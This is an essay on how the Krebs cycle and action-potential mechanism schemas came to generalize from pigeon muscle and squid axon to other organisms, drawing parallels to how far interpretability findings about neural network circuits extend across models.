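# How Four Biological Mechanism Schemas Became General, and What Interpretability Research Has of the Same Conditions

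## Mechanism schemas and their scope

A mechanism schema is an abstract description of how some type of thing works, which a scientist can fill in with the parts involved in a particular case. Much of what an introductory biology course teaches takes this form. Students learn the Krebs cycle, the repeating series of chemical reactions in which cells that use oxygen break down fuel; the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre; synaptic transmission, by which one nerve cell signals the next; and protein synthesis, by which cells build proteins according to their genes.

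Biologists worked out these four mechanisms in a few preparations, which are the tissues, cells or extracts used in experiments. They used pigeon muscle for the Krebs cycle, the squid's giant nerve fibre for the action potential, frog muscle for synaptic transmission, and extracts of rat liver and other cells for protein synthesis. Textbooks now apply the results far beyond those preparations and, in the case of protein synthesis, to nearly every organism. How these accounts came to hold so widely is relevant to researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, because they also examine one or a few systems and want to know how far their findings generalize.

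### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science took up the idea of mechanism in earnest around 2000, mostly by looking at what biologists do. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up and an end state, a definition that much of the later literature quotes. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do.

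DNA replication is an easy example of a mechanism. A double helix unwinds and exposes the bases, the chemical letters along each strand. Weak charges on these bases attract matching bases, which bond to them, and after several more stages there are two helices. Each stage brings about the next, so if a biologist cannot say how one stage leads to another, the explanation is incomplete at that step. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and their charges and rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of the bond, because their problems seldom require it. Other fields may stop at a different level.

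According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many later writers prefer a minimal version of this definition, which drops the requirement that a mechanism work regularly. It requires only parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organized, are responsible for a phenomenon. This version suits biology better. *Mechanisms and Laws* (Craver and Kaiser, 2013) gives the example of the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical messenger at a synapse, which is a mechanism even though it works roughly one time in ten. The minimal version still excludes correlations and bare sequences, such as Wednesday following Tuesday. A stopped clock, an example from *Mechanisms and Models* (Darden, 2008), is a machine but not a mechanism, because nothing in it is active.

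### Schemas, abstraction and scope

Biologists usually want to describe a type of mechanism rather than every detail of a single case. Machamer and colleagues introduced the term "mechanism schema" for a shortened, abstract description of such a type, which can be filled in with known parts and activities. A particular case that fills in the schema, such as one species' version of the mechanism, is an instantiation.

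A schema is usually filled in gradually. *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden 2002) illustrates this with selection. At its most abstract, the schema has three stages: something produces variants, the variants face a challenge, and some benefit more than others. If the variants are organisms and the challenge comes from their environment, the schema describes natural selection. If they are cells of the immune system, it describes clonal selection, in which the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies match an invader. Adding more detail gives a single case, such as the spread of stout beaks among Galápagos finches that must crack hard seeds in a drought.

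A mechanism description with gaps is only a sketch, and nobody can instantiate it yet. Darden classifies the components of a mechanism as black, grey or glass boxes. A black box is a component whose function is unknown. A grey box is one whose role biologists know or suspect, though they don't know what fills it. A glass box is one whose workings are known and well supported by evidence. A sketch becomes a schema when its black and grey boxes become glass boxes, often one at a time.

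How much detail a description leaves out is its degree of abstraction. How many systems it holds in is its scope. People run the two together, and Machamer and colleagues separate them with a diagram that James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, published in his 1965 textbook. In the diagram an arrow labelled "transcription" leads from DNA to RNA, a second arrow labelled "translation" leads from RNA to protein, and a looping arrow on DNA stands for its duplication. Transcription is the copying of a stretch of DNA into RNA, a related molecule; translation is the use of that RNA to set the order of amino acids, the links in a protein chain. Everything else is missing: which gene, which protein, which organism, what supplies the energy, where in the cell it all happens. Leave out the duplication loop and set the result beside two schemas that hold for certain viruses:

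- DNA → RNA → protein, for most protein synthesis in most species
- RNA → protein, for some viruses whose genetic material is RNA
- RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV

All three contain only kinds of molecule and arrows, so they are equally abstract, but their scopes differ greatly. The top line applies to most life on Earth, while the other two apply only to particular groups of viruses. The extra step in retroviruses, which had no arrow in Watson's diagram, depends on reverse transcriptase, an enzyme discovered in 1970 that copies RNA back into DNA.

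Abstraction and scope can also change together. If a biologist adds to the top line that the DNA sits in a nucleus, the schema becomes less abstract and no longer covers bacteria, which have no nucleus. But removing detail does not guarantee wider scope. A description of how a single pancreas cell makes insulin still describes only that cell, however brief it is. A diagram doesn't show its scope either. Craver and Kaiser note that the drawings of mechanisms in biology textbooks are usually cartoons of a single representative case. Biologists have to examine other cases to find out whether they resemble it.

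Findings from one species sometimes fail to extend to others. The hereditary mechanisms in Gregor Mendel's peas turned out to be widespread, but his attempt to extend his results to hawkweed failed because, as others found later, hawkweed can reproduce without sex. Hugo de Vries thought the evening primrose was an excellent plant for studying how new forms arise, but his conclusions did not generalize because its chromosomes behave in an extremely rare way. Researchers could not tell in advance whether the pea or the primrose was typical.

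### Theories that have exceptions

Machamer and colleagues observe that when molecular biologists and neurobiologists speak of a "theory", they sometimes mean a set of nested schemas, most of them less than universal. In this sense, the theory of molecular biology consists chiefly of the schemas for DNA replication, protein synthesis and the many ways in which cells switch genes on and off. Schemas serve the purposes that people expect theories to serve. Biologists can use the protein synthesis schema, for instance, to predict the order of amino acids in a protein from the order of bases in its gene. Many schemas have what the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner called a "middle range", meaning that they apply, with variations, to a group such as the vertebrates or the bacteria.

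This is very different from the older philosophical view that a theory is a system of axioms and the axioms are laws of nature. Craver's *Structures of Scientific Theories* lists what that view required of a law: it had to be a statement about the world rather than a truth of logic, general in form, true without exception, and unlimited in scope, not restricted to one place or period. Many added that it must hold by physical necessity. Protein synthesis and the genetic code are among biology's best candidates for laws, but they don't meet these requirements, because they probably do not hold for any life in distant solar systems and viruses on Earth are exceptions to them.

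Beatty (1995) argues in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that every distinctively biological generalization describes something evolution happened to produce, and that biology therefore has no laws. He uses the Krebs cycle as an example. A list of its eight reactions, with their starting materials, enzymes and temperatures, belongs to chemistry, and its truth does not depend on evolution. But whether organisms that use oxygen run those reactions depends on which enzymes they can make, and so on their genes, which natural selection and mutation can change. There are also exceptions, since some organisms bypass two of the steps through the glyoxylate shunt. Beatty finds two sorts of contingency. Selection may later make rare what it once made common. More strongly, the same starting point under the same selection pressures can lead to different outcomes, because mutations arise by chance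 and there is often more than one good way to meet a need.

The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that an exception may show only that a rule does not apply. Mendel's rule of segregation states that half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. If the rule covers only organisms of the right type, an organism with biased ratios is not a counterexample. Beatty replies that this depends on how one specifies the type. The usual formulation covers sexual organisms, and some of those break the rule. A formulation that includes whatever conditions guarantee the result is no longer an empirical claim. Beatty seems to have the better argument, and anyone who defends a schema by narrowing its domain after each counterexample risks leaving it with no empirical content.

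*Laws of biological design*, a reply to Beatty, offers a counterexample from viruses. The protein shell of a spherical virus consists of 60T subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers, so a shell can have 60, 180 or 240 subunits but not 120. The paper argues that this is a distinctly biological law even if spherical viruses did not have to evolve. But Beatty had already exempted whatever follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, so the example counts against him only if the rule is more than geometry applied to protein.

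Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, accepts that biological generalizations are contingent but denies that this is peculiar to biology. The fixed rate of acceleration in Galileo's law of free fall depends on the mass of the Earth, which could have been different. The conservation of matter fails in nuclear reactions, but scientists still use it every day because they know where it fails. Mitchell places generalizations on a continuum according to how stable the conditions they depend on are across space and time. The conservation of mass-energy is near the stable end, the fact that all the coins in a certain philosopher's pocket are copper is at the other end, and Mendel's rules are in between.

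Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that whether a generalization explains depends on its invariance, not its stability. A relation between two quantities is invariant if it would still hold under an intervention, meaning a change to one quantity that could affect the other only through the first. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it. The relation fails if the stretch is too great, and other springs behave differently, but within the spring's working range it correctly describes what a given stretch will do, and so it explains the spring's pull. By contrast, the background radiation that fills the universe is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero everywhere. This fact is very general, but changing the radiation in one region would not change it in another, so the general fact does not explain the local one. Woodward concludes that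 a generalization about how a particular neural circuit responds to stimulation can be explanatory even if few other organisms have the circuit.

A mechanism worked out in one preparation may fully explain that preparation and still have almost no scope. Extending the explanation to other systems takes separate evidence, and Craver and Kaiser are sharper on this point than either Mitchell or Woodward. They are responding to Bert Leuridan, who argued that mechanisms cannot replace laws if "law" means a regularity stable enough to use. Craver and Kaiser note that all parties to the debate agree that strict laws have little application in biology and that stable regularities remain. But calling a regularity stable, they answer, only asserts that it extends to new cases, without explaining why it should or how to tell when it will. A reason has to come from similarity in the underlying mechanism,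 which one can check at the stages where two systems are most likely to differ, or from the history that produced both.

### What "general" requires

For these four cases, a schema is general when many systems instantiate it and, just as important, biologists know its limits. Darden describes a common and productive strategy of overextending a successful result, then specializing it when anomalies appear. After discovering retroviruses, biologists kept the schema for protein synthesis but added an arrow from RNA to DNA for that small domain, and they came to know the scope of the main schema better.

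Three conditions might explain how the four schemas became general. Conservation means that lineages with a common ancestor have kept a mechanism or its parts. A quantitative model is an equation or numerical rule whose predictions can be compared with measurements. A linking experiment connects two systems, methods or fields, for example by using a part from one species in another.

### Neural networks

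An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. A training algorithm starts from random weights, runs the network on many examples, and after each batch shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The training seed fixes the random starting point, so two runs that differ only in their seed give networks of the same design with different weights, even if their outputs are nearly alike. Interpretability research studies the internal mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs. Its counterpart to a worked-out biological mechanism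 is a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit much as a physiologist would, by switching a component off, or replacing its value with the one it had on another input, and measuring what happens to the output. The result is evidence about the network they tested. The circuit's scope includes a network from another seed only if that network does the same computation with the same arrangement of parts.

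## The Krebs cycle, from pigeon muscle to other organisms

Cells that use oxygen get most of their energy by stripping hydrogen from food and passing it, through a series of carriers, to oxygen. Most of that hydrogen comes off in the Krebs cycle. The cycle takes in carbon two atoms at a time, as acetyl groups, which are fragments of acetic acid that earlier reactions make from sugar, fat and protein. It gives off carbon dioxide. Biochemists also call it the citric acid cycle or the tricarboxylic acid cycle, and textbooks usually divide it into eight steps:

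| Step | What happens | Carbons in the product | What comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An acetyl group (two carbons), which a carrier called coenzyme A delivers, joins oxaloacetate (four carbons) to make citrate | 6 | Coenzyme A |
| 2 | Citrate rearranges into isocitrate | 6 | Nothing |
| 3 | Isocitrate becomes α-ketoglutarate | 5 | Carbon dioxide, two hydrogens |
| 4 | α-ketoglutarate becomes succinyl coenzyme A | 4 | Carbon dioxide, two hydrogens |
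| 5 | Succinyl coenzyme A becomes succinate | 4 | Coenzyme A, and energy for one ATP (the cell's energy carrier) or its close relative GTP |
| 6 | Succinate becomes fumarate | 4 | Two hydrogens |
| 7 | Fumarate takes up water and becomes malate | 4 | Nothing |
| 8 | Malate becomes oxaloacetate | 4 | Two hydrogens |

Two carbons enter the cycle at step 1, two leave at steps 3 and 4, and step 8 restores the oxaloacetate that step 1 used. The cycle also releases eight hydrogen atoms, and turning them into water takes two molecules of oxygen.

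### Experiments on minced pigeon muscle

Hans Krebs, a biochemist who left Germany in 1933 and later settled in Sheffield, described the discovery of the cycle in his Nobel lecture, *The citric acid cycle* (Krebs, 1953). He began with the Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg, who tested more than 60 organic substances on isolated animal tissue, chiefly muscle, between 1906 and 1920. The tissue quickly oxidized the salts of a few acids, including succinate, fumarate, malate and citrate. For about twenty years nobody could connect this with the oxidation of carbohydrate, muscle's main fuel. According to the review *Regulation and function of the mammalian tricarboxylic acid cycle*, researchers assumed that respiration consumed the four-carbon acids as fuel.

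The idea of a closed loop also predated Krebs's work. The historian Frederic Holmes, who reconstructed that work from Krebs's laboratory notebooks, describes an earlier cyclic scheme in *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus* (Holmes, 1998). Thunberg, Franz Knoop and Heinrich Wieland had developed it by the mid-1920s. In it, two molecules of acetic acid combine to make succinate. By 1930 biochemists had evidence for every reaction in the scheme except this one. Krebs tested the scheme in 1933 without success and spent most of the next four years on other ideas.

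Researchers chose pigeon breast muscle mainly because it can still oxidize fuel after being minced, and whether it was typical had little to do with the choice. Most tissues soon lose this ability because enzymes from the broken cells destroy molecules that the reactions need. Albert Szent-Györgyi's laboratory in Hungary found in 1935 that the breast muscle, the pigeon's main flight muscle, keeps it.

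In April 1937 Krebs read a short paper by Carl Martius and Knoop, who had worked out how citrate breaks down to α-ketoglutarate. Krebs already had evidence that animal tissues can make citrate from a four-carbon acid and pyruvate, a three-carbon product of sugar breakdown, but he had treated this as a side reaction because it seemed too slow. Now the two ends met. Within days he and his research assistant, William Johnson, confirmed the breakdown in pigeon muscle. On 4 June Johnson found that oxaloacetate alone produced citrate in the absence of oxygen. Three days later he added a small amount of citrate to muscle and measured how much more oxygen it took up. The increase was more than twice what burning the added citrate would require. (In the Nobel lecture Krebs placed the discovery of this effect before the Martius and Knoop paper, but the notebooks are the better evidence.)

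The arithmetic shows why a linear chain of reactions could not explain this result. Burning one molecule of citrate completely takes four and a half molecules of oxygen:

C₆H₈O₇ + 4½ O₂ → 6 CO₂ + 4 H₂O

Burning a molecule of citrate completely uses 4.5 molecules of oxygen, but the muscle took up more than nine extra molecules of oxygen for each molecule of citrate added. The citrate must therefore have repeatedly helped the tissue burn something else. In Krebs's scheme, each turn of the cycle burns one acetyl group and uses two molecules of oxygen, so five turns for each added citrate molecule would use ten.

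A catalytic effect does not establish this particular loop, though. In December 1936 Frederick Stare and Carl Baumann had shown that tiny amounts of fumarate raise the respiration of pigeon muscle by far more than oxidizing the fumarate could, and that the fumarate is still there afterwards. Szent-Györgyi's explanation was that the four-carbon acids carry hydrogen. One acid picks up hydrogen from food, turns into another, passes the hydrogen on and turns back. Such a shuttle also regenerates the acids, but it never changes their carbon skeletons, so it cannot explain how a four-carbon acid turns into six-carbon citrate or how citrate turns back into a four-carbon acid.

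Malonate resembles succinate closely enough to occupy the enzyme for step 6, which keeps the enzyme from acting on succinate. When Krebs and Johnson added malonate to muscle, much of the citrate ended up as succinate, as expected if the acids form a series and malonate blocks it at that step.

Blocking the cycle also allows a more precise numerical test. If succinate cannot return to oxaloacetate, each molecule of fumarate added to the muscle should let it oxidize exactly one molecule of pyruvate, and should itself end up as succinate. In 1940 Krebs and Leonard Eggleston found this one-to-one relation in poisoned muscle. It is better evidence for a cycle than the 1937 ratio, because a substance that merely stimulated respiration would not be expected to act in whole-number proportions.

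### The labelling puzzle and the missing entry step

In 1941 an experiment with isotopes seemed to show that citrate was not part of the cycle. Harland Wood, Chester Werkman and colleagues gave pigeon liver pyruvate and carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon, then looked for the heavy carbon in α-ketoglutarate. According to Ogston's summary in *Interpretation of Experiments on Metabolic processes, using Isotopic Tracer Elements* (1948), it appeared only in the acid group next to the molecule's keto group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen).

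Labelled carbon dioxide joins pyruvate to make oxaloacetate with the label at one end. Citrate has a central carbon atom bonded to a hydroxyl group (oxygen and hydrogen), an acid group and two identical arms. One arm comes from the oxaloacetate and carries the label at its tip, and the other comes from the acetyl group. In the next step the hydroxyl group moves onto one of the arms, and that arm becomes the keto end of α-ketoglutarate. If the two arms are interchangeable, the hydroxyl group should move to the labelled arm half the time, and the label should divide equally between the two ends of α-ketoglutarate. The label did not divide equally, so Wood and colleagues concluded that citrate could not be an intermediate.

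Biochemists responded by moving citrate to a side branch and putting a related six-carbon acid in its place. According to Holmes, this temporary complication led to the name "tricarboxylic acid cycle", which covers all the acids that might fill the position.

In 1948 the Oxford chemist Alexander Ogston found the flaw in the argument against citrate. An enzyme is not symmetrical, so two chemically identical groups on a molecule may not be interchangeable to it. Suppose an enzyme grips citrate at three points: one site holds the acid group on the central carbon and the other two hold the arms, but only one of the arm sites can carry out the reaction. If the arms were swapped, the central acid group would point away from its site, so the molecule fits only one way round. The arm from oxaloacetate therefore always reacts and the other never does. Ogston's note also discussed glycine, an amino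 acid, because David Shemin had used the same argument to exclude a symmetrical intermediate in its formation.

Ogston had shown only that the labelling result did not rule out citrate. In 1949, Van Potter and Charles Heidelberger tested the question directly. They let tissue make labelled citrate, isolated it, and converted it to α-ketoglutarate. The label again appeared at one end only, although the material had certainly passed through citrate. Step 4 removes the labelled carbon as carbon dioxide, so both carbons that leave in a given turn come from the oxaloacetate, and the newly arrived acetyl carbons stay in for at least another turn.

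In 1937 Krebs did not know what combined with oxaloacetate to form citrate, so he wrote "triose", a three-carbon sugar, as a placeholder. Around 1951 Fritz Lipmann, Feodor Lynen, Joseph Stern and Severo Ochoa identified it, through several lines of work, as acetyl coenzyme A. Lynen had obtained it from yeast, and Ochoa's laboratory showed that an enzyme from pig heart would combine it with oxaloacetate to form citrate. Biochemists also added two intermediates that the 1937 scheme lacked, oxalosuccinate (which forms briefly within step 3) and succinyl coenzyme A. These discoveries did not change the order of the acids Krebs had listed.

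### Other fuels and other animals

Krebs and Johnson originally claimed only that the cycle was the preferred route by which animal tissues oxidize carbohydrate. Others soon extended it to different fuels. In 1943 two groups reported that acetoacetate, a product of fat breakdown, makes animal tissue form citrate if oxaloacetate is present. This proved little because, as Krebs and Eggleston pointed out, oxaloacetate alone forms plenty of citrate. From 1944 on, isotope experiments answered this objection by showing that carbon atoms from fatty acids end up in the acids of the cycle. By Krebs's count, the breakdown of 13 of the 20 common amino acids leads into the cycle, and these make up more than three quarters of casein, the main protein in milk. He estimated that about two-thirds of the energy that higher organisms obtain from food comes from this shared final stage.

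Several kinds of evidence showed that the cycle also operates in other animals. Biochemists found the individual reactions in many tissues, at rates high enough for the cycle to be the main route of respiration. Malonate inhibited respiration in every animal tissue they tried. Succinate accumulated even when they injected malonate into a living animal, so the result did not depend on mincing the tissue. Rudolph Peters found that another poison, fluoroacetate, acts at a different point in the cycle. Animals injected with it accumulate citrate, as expected if tissues normally make citrate and the poison prevents its removal.

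Few researchers seem to have repeated the catalytic experiment, at least with citrate. Livingston, Williams and Barnes (1962), in *Augmentation of Oxygen Consumption of Rat Brain in vitro*, reported that citrate raised the oxygen use of rat brain slices by as much as 27%, and the only similar report they could find was Krebs and Johnson's on pigeon muscle. Such a percentage doesn't show catalysis, because that requires comparing the extra oxygen with the amount of citrate added. The case for the cycle in animals generally depends much more on work with enzymes, inhibitors and isotopes.

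Some animal tissues gave negative results at first. Krebs attributed these to membranes that kept the test substances out, or to enzymes that the preparation had destroyed. An explanation like this can be used to excuse any failure, but it also implies that better handling should reveal the cycle. Krebs reported that researchers had found the cycle wherever they had overcome the technical difficulty.

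### The dispute over yeast and bacteria

Krebs was more cautious about microbes. By 1953 the rates were high enough in organisms as different as the soil bacterium *Azotobacter*, the photosynthetic bacterium *Rhodospirillum rubrum*, and bean and pea seedlings. In yeast, however, the enzymes that oxidize malate and citrate worked at no more than 5 to 25% of the expected rate. When baker's yeast oxidized acetate labelled with radioactive carbon, the four-carbon acids inside the cells remained unlabelled, though they should have picked up the label if the acetate was passing through them. Krebs allowed that barriers inside the cell might keep newly made acids apart from the existing stock, but he did not treat that as an answer. He called the final route of oxidation in yeast and in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* "an open problem", even though both contain the reactions of the cycle.

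He also saw that a microbe might run the reactions mainly to make building materials for growth and get its energy some other way. The intermediate α-ketoglutarate, for example, is the starting point for glutamate, several other amino acids and the ring-shaped molecules in blood pigment. Finding the enzymes or intermediates in a cell therefore did not show that the cycle was its main source of energy. Someone had to measure how much carbon went through the cycle, or disable it and see what the cell lost.

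Both kinds of evidence came quickly for *E. coli*. In 1954 Earl Swim and Lester Krampitz concluded from isotope experiments that the bacterium oxidizes acetate mainly through the cycle. Two years later Charles Gilvarg and Bernard Davis studied a mutant that lacked the enzyme for step 1. The mutant could not oxidize acetate properly and needed glutamate or a related compound to grow, so the same enzyme served both energy and synthesis. By the 1980s researchers could estimate the flow through each major step in living *E. coli* by feeding it labelled acetate and using magnetic resonance to measure the pattern of heavy carbon in its glutamate.

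The barriers mattered a good deal in yeast. Intact cells take up the cycle's acids poorly, but extracted mitochondria, the compartments where yeast and animal cells carry out respiration, oxidize them readily. Growing conditions also matter, because yeast with plenty of sugar ferments it and makes much less of the cycle's enzymes. The clearest evidence again came from mutants, since yeast that lacks the enzyme for step 2 cannot live on acetate. The schema held in yeast and *E. coli*, but only in respiring cells, a condition that studying pigeon flight muscle alone would not have revealed.

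### Versions that change the loop

In the closing pages of the lecture, Krebs said that the reactions of the cycle occur in representatives of all forms of life. He then attributed "the same mechanism of energy production" to all of them and took this as a sign of common descent, although a shortage of other workable chemical routes might also explain it. But he had just left open how yeast and *E. coli* get their energy, and the claim of a shared mechanism has not held up. Many organisms have the reactions but don't use them to produce energy, and some lack the full set.

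The ordinary cycle cannot make any additional four-carbon acid from acetate, because two carbons enter and two leave on each turn. Yet many bacteria and fungi grow with acetate as their only source of carbon, building sugars and everything else from it. To explain this, Kornberg and Krebs (1957), in *Synthesis of cell constituents from C2-units by a modified tricarboxylic acid cycle*, proposed the glyoxylate cycle, drawing on two enzymes that others had recently described. One splits isocitrate into succinate and glyoxylate, a two-carbon acid. The other joins the glyoxylate to a second acetyl group to make malate. This skips both of the steps that release carbon dioxide, so for every two acetyl groups that enter, one molecule of succinate is left over for growth.

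The glyoxylate cycle, a variant of the Krebs cycle, keeps the condensation with oxaloacetate, the formation of isocitrate, and the steps from succinate back to oxaloacetate, but it doesn't oxidize the acetyl group to carbon dioxide. Plants and some protists also have this cycle, and in germinating seeds it helps turn stored fat into sugar. Animals generally lack it, with nematode embryos as the accepted exception. Because mammals lack it, they can't make a net gain of sugar from ordinary fatty acids.

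A more drastic change is to run the whole cycle backwards. In 1966 Michael Evans, Bob Buchanan and Daniel Arnon proposed that a green sulphur bacterium, *Chlorobium thiosulfatophilum*, does this to build carbon compounds from carbon dioxide. Each turn takes in two molecules of carbon dioxide, produces one acetyl group, and uses energy that the bacterium gets from light. Several steps in the ordinary cycle strongly favour the forward direction, so the bacterium needs different enzymes for them. Other microbiologists doubted the proposal until about 1980, when researchers found the citrate-splitting enzyme in a closely related strain. This variant keeps the acids and their order but changes the direction, some of the enzymes and the purpose. Whether *Chlorobium* counts as an instance of the schema therefore depends on whether the schema includes a direction. Leaving the direction out makes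 the description more abstract and, in this case, widens its scope.

The cycle's direction is also hard to tell from an organism's genes. In 2018 two groups reported bacteria that run the cycle backwards using the ordinary enzyme for step 1, a reaction most biochemists had thought irreversible inside cells. As for which direction is older, *Regulation and function of the mammalian tricarboxylic acid cycle* links the rise of the oxidative form to the build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere, which could accept the hydrogen the cycle removes.

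In other microbes the loop does not close. When *E. coli* grows without oxygen, it makes hardly any of the enzyme for step 4. Steps 1 to 3 still run forwards as far as α-ketoglutarate, while oxaloacetate goes backwards through malate and fumarate to succinate. These two branches supply building materials, the role Krebs had suspected for some microbes, but they lack the defining feature of the 1937 scheme, the return to the starting point.

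Genome sequencing allowed biologists to check how common such arrangements are. Martijn Huynen, Thomas Dandekar and Peer Bork (1999) looked for the genes of the cycle's enzymes in 19 complete genomes and found the cycle incomplete or absent in most of them. Their sample may overstate how often this happens, because early sequencing projects favoured disease-causing microbes with small genomes, which often take what they need from a host. A missing gene also doesn't prove that a step is missing, since other enzymes may do the same job. Microbiologists believed for decades that cyanobacteria, which photosynthesize as plants do, had a broken cycle because they lack the usual enzyme for step 4. In 2011 Shuyi Zhang and Donald Bryant found two other enzymes in a cyanobacterium that together convert α-ketoglutarate to succinate by a different route. Still, such discoveries are unlikely to show that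 most of the 19 genomes encode a complete cycle, and the individual reactions clearly occur far more widely than the complete cycle does.

Even mammals, where the case for the textbook cycle is strongest, have a variant. Paige Arnold, Lydia Finley and colleagues (2022) compared which genes many human cell lines depend on, and found a group whose products could form a second loop. Citrate leaves the mitochondrion, and an enzyme in the surrounding fluid splits it into acetyl coenzyme A and oxaloacetate. The oxaloacetate becomes malate, which goes back into the mitochondrion and turns into oxaloacetate again. This loop still returns to its starting point, but it keeps only steps 1 and 8 of the textbook cycle. It releases no carbon dioxide because the acetyl group leaves without being broken down, and the cell can use that group to make fats. Mouse embryonic stem cells switch towards this version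 as they begin to specialize, and when the researchers blocked it, the cells failed to make the transition.

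## The action potential, from squid axon to other excitable cells

Physiologists extended their account of the nerve impulse by starting from equations fitted to one nerve fibre of the squid, measuring new parameter values for each tissue, and adding terms where the existing ones were inadequate. This differs from the Krebs cycle, which biochemists extended by looking for the same reactions in other organisms.

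A nerve cell sends signals along its axon, a fibre that can be metres long in large animals. At rest, the inside of an axon is roughly 65 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt) negative relative to the outside. If a stimulus brings the voltage far enough towards zero, the voltage rises sharply, becomes positive for a fraction of a millisecond, and drops back. This is the action potential, or spike. Current from the active stretch of membrane excites the next stretch, which then spikes too, so the signal travels without fading. Muscle cells and some gland cells also produce spikes, and physiologists call all such cells excitable.

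### Why the squid

The voltage comes from ions, which are electrically charged atoms. Cells hold much more potassium and much less sodium than the fluid around them. If a membrane lets only potassium through, potassium leaks out and makes the inside more negative until the voltage pulls ions back in as fast as they leave. The voltage that balances the flow is the ion's equilibrium potential, about −77 mV for potassium in the squid axon. Sodium is more concentrated outside, so its equilibrium potential is positive, about +50 mV.

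In 1902 the German physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed that the resting membrane lets only potassium through and loses this selectivity during activity. He expected the voltage to fall to zero at the height of a spike (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*). In 1939 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley slid a fine electrode into a squid axon and found that the voltage inside rose well above zero during a spike. Ten years later Hodgkin and Bernard Katz showed that the spike shrinks when the seawater around the axon contains less sodium, and disappears when it contains none. This suggested that the membrane briefly becomes permeable to sodium, which rushes in.

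Researchers chose the squid, like pigeon muscle, because it was convenient. Its giant axons, which trigger the jet of water it uses to escape, are up to a millimetre across, hundreds of times as wide as most human axons. That is wide enough for an experimenter to run a wire down the middle.

### The voltage clamp

Permeability depends on voltage, but ions crossing the membrane change the voltage, which changes the permeability again. In an ordinary recording this loop finishes in a few milliseconds, and researchers cannot tell which change caused which.

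Mackey and Santillán (2018), in *Mathematics, Biology, and Physics*, trace the solution to Kenneth Cole's laboratory in Chicago. Cole and George Marmont used a long internal electrode and a feedback circuit, built with vacuum tubes developed for radar, to keep a whole length of axon at the same voltage. The axon still fired in an all-or-nothing way, so the experimenter also had to control the voltage itself, using a voltage clamp. In a voltage clamp, an amplifier compares the membrane voltage with a chosen value and supplies the current needed to remove the difference. If ions carry charge in, the amplifier takes the same amount out, so the current it supplies directly measures the ionic current.

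When Hodgkin and Huxley stepped the voltage towards zero and held it there, current first flowed inwards for a millisecond or so, then outwards for as long as the step lasted. To separate the two components, they repeated each step after replacing most of the sodium in the seawater with choline, an ion that cannot get through the membrane. They assumed that this left the potassium current unchanged and only rescaled the sodium current, multiplying it at every moment by the same factor k. If I is the total current in seawater and I′ the total in low sodium, the potassium current cancels when one subtracts:

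I − I′ = (1 − k) I_Na

Early in each record the potassium current has hardly begun, so k is the ratio of the two currents at that point. Dividing the difference between the two currents by 1 − k gives the sodium current, and the rest of I is the potassium current plus a small leak.

The separation could be checked at the sodium equilibrium potential, where there should be no net sodium flow, so the early current should vanish there and reverse beyond it. *Propagation of electrical signals along giant nerve fibres* reports that this critical voltage moves by 55 mV for a tenfold change in sodium concentration at 8 °C, as physical chemistry predicts for a sodium electrode. The late current hardly changed with sodium concentration, and it had the right sign and size to bring the voltage back down after a spike.

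### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put these measurements into one equation for a patch of membrane. In the modern sign convention it reads:

C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴(V − V_K) − g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) − g_l(V − V_l)

- V is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and I is the current supplied from outside the patch.
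- C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, about one microfarad per square centimetre. C dV/dt is the current that goes into changing the voltage.
- g_K and g_Na are the largest conductances the membrane can have for potassium and sodium. Conductance measures how easily current flows.
- n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of those maxima in use at a given moment.
- V_K and V_Na are the equilibrium potentials. The further V is from an ion's equilibrium potential, the harder that ion is driven.
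- The last term is a small, constant leak, mostly of chloride.

Under a voltage clamp dV/dt is zero, so the supplied current I equals the sum of the ionic currents.

The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and obey the same kind of rate equation. For n it is

dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n

Hodgkin and Huxley offered a picture to go with this. Suppose potassium can cross only where four charged particles all sit in the right position. Then n is the proportion of particles in that position, α_n is the rate at which the others move into it, β_n is the rate at which particles leave it, and n⁴ is the chance that all four are in place. For sodium, three activating particles (m) must be in place and one blocking particle must be out of the way, which happens with probability h. The rates depend only on the voltage at that instant. For potassium, in thousandths of a second,

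α_n = 0.01(10 − V) / (e^((10 − V)/10) − 1)  and  β_n = 0.125 e^(−V/80)

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to match the shape of the records. When the voltage steps up, potassium conductance rises after a delay, but when the voltage steps back, the conductance begins to fall at once. The fourth power of a smoothly rising variable, n, behaves this way. It also magnifies changes in n. In one axon, a 63 mV step raised n from 0.315 to 0.891, less than threefold, while the conductance rose 64-fold. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the delay slightly better, but Hodgkin and Huxley decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra complication.

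The spike follows from the different speeds of the three variables. Near rest, at 6 °C, m adjusts in about a quarter of a millisecond, while n takes over five and h over eight. A small rise in voltage opens the sodium pathway, and sodium enters and raises the voltage more, which opens the pathway further. Then h falls, which shuts off sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage down. Because n and h recover slowly, the voltage dips below its resting value and the axon cannot fire again for a few milliseconds.

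### Predicting the speed of the impulse

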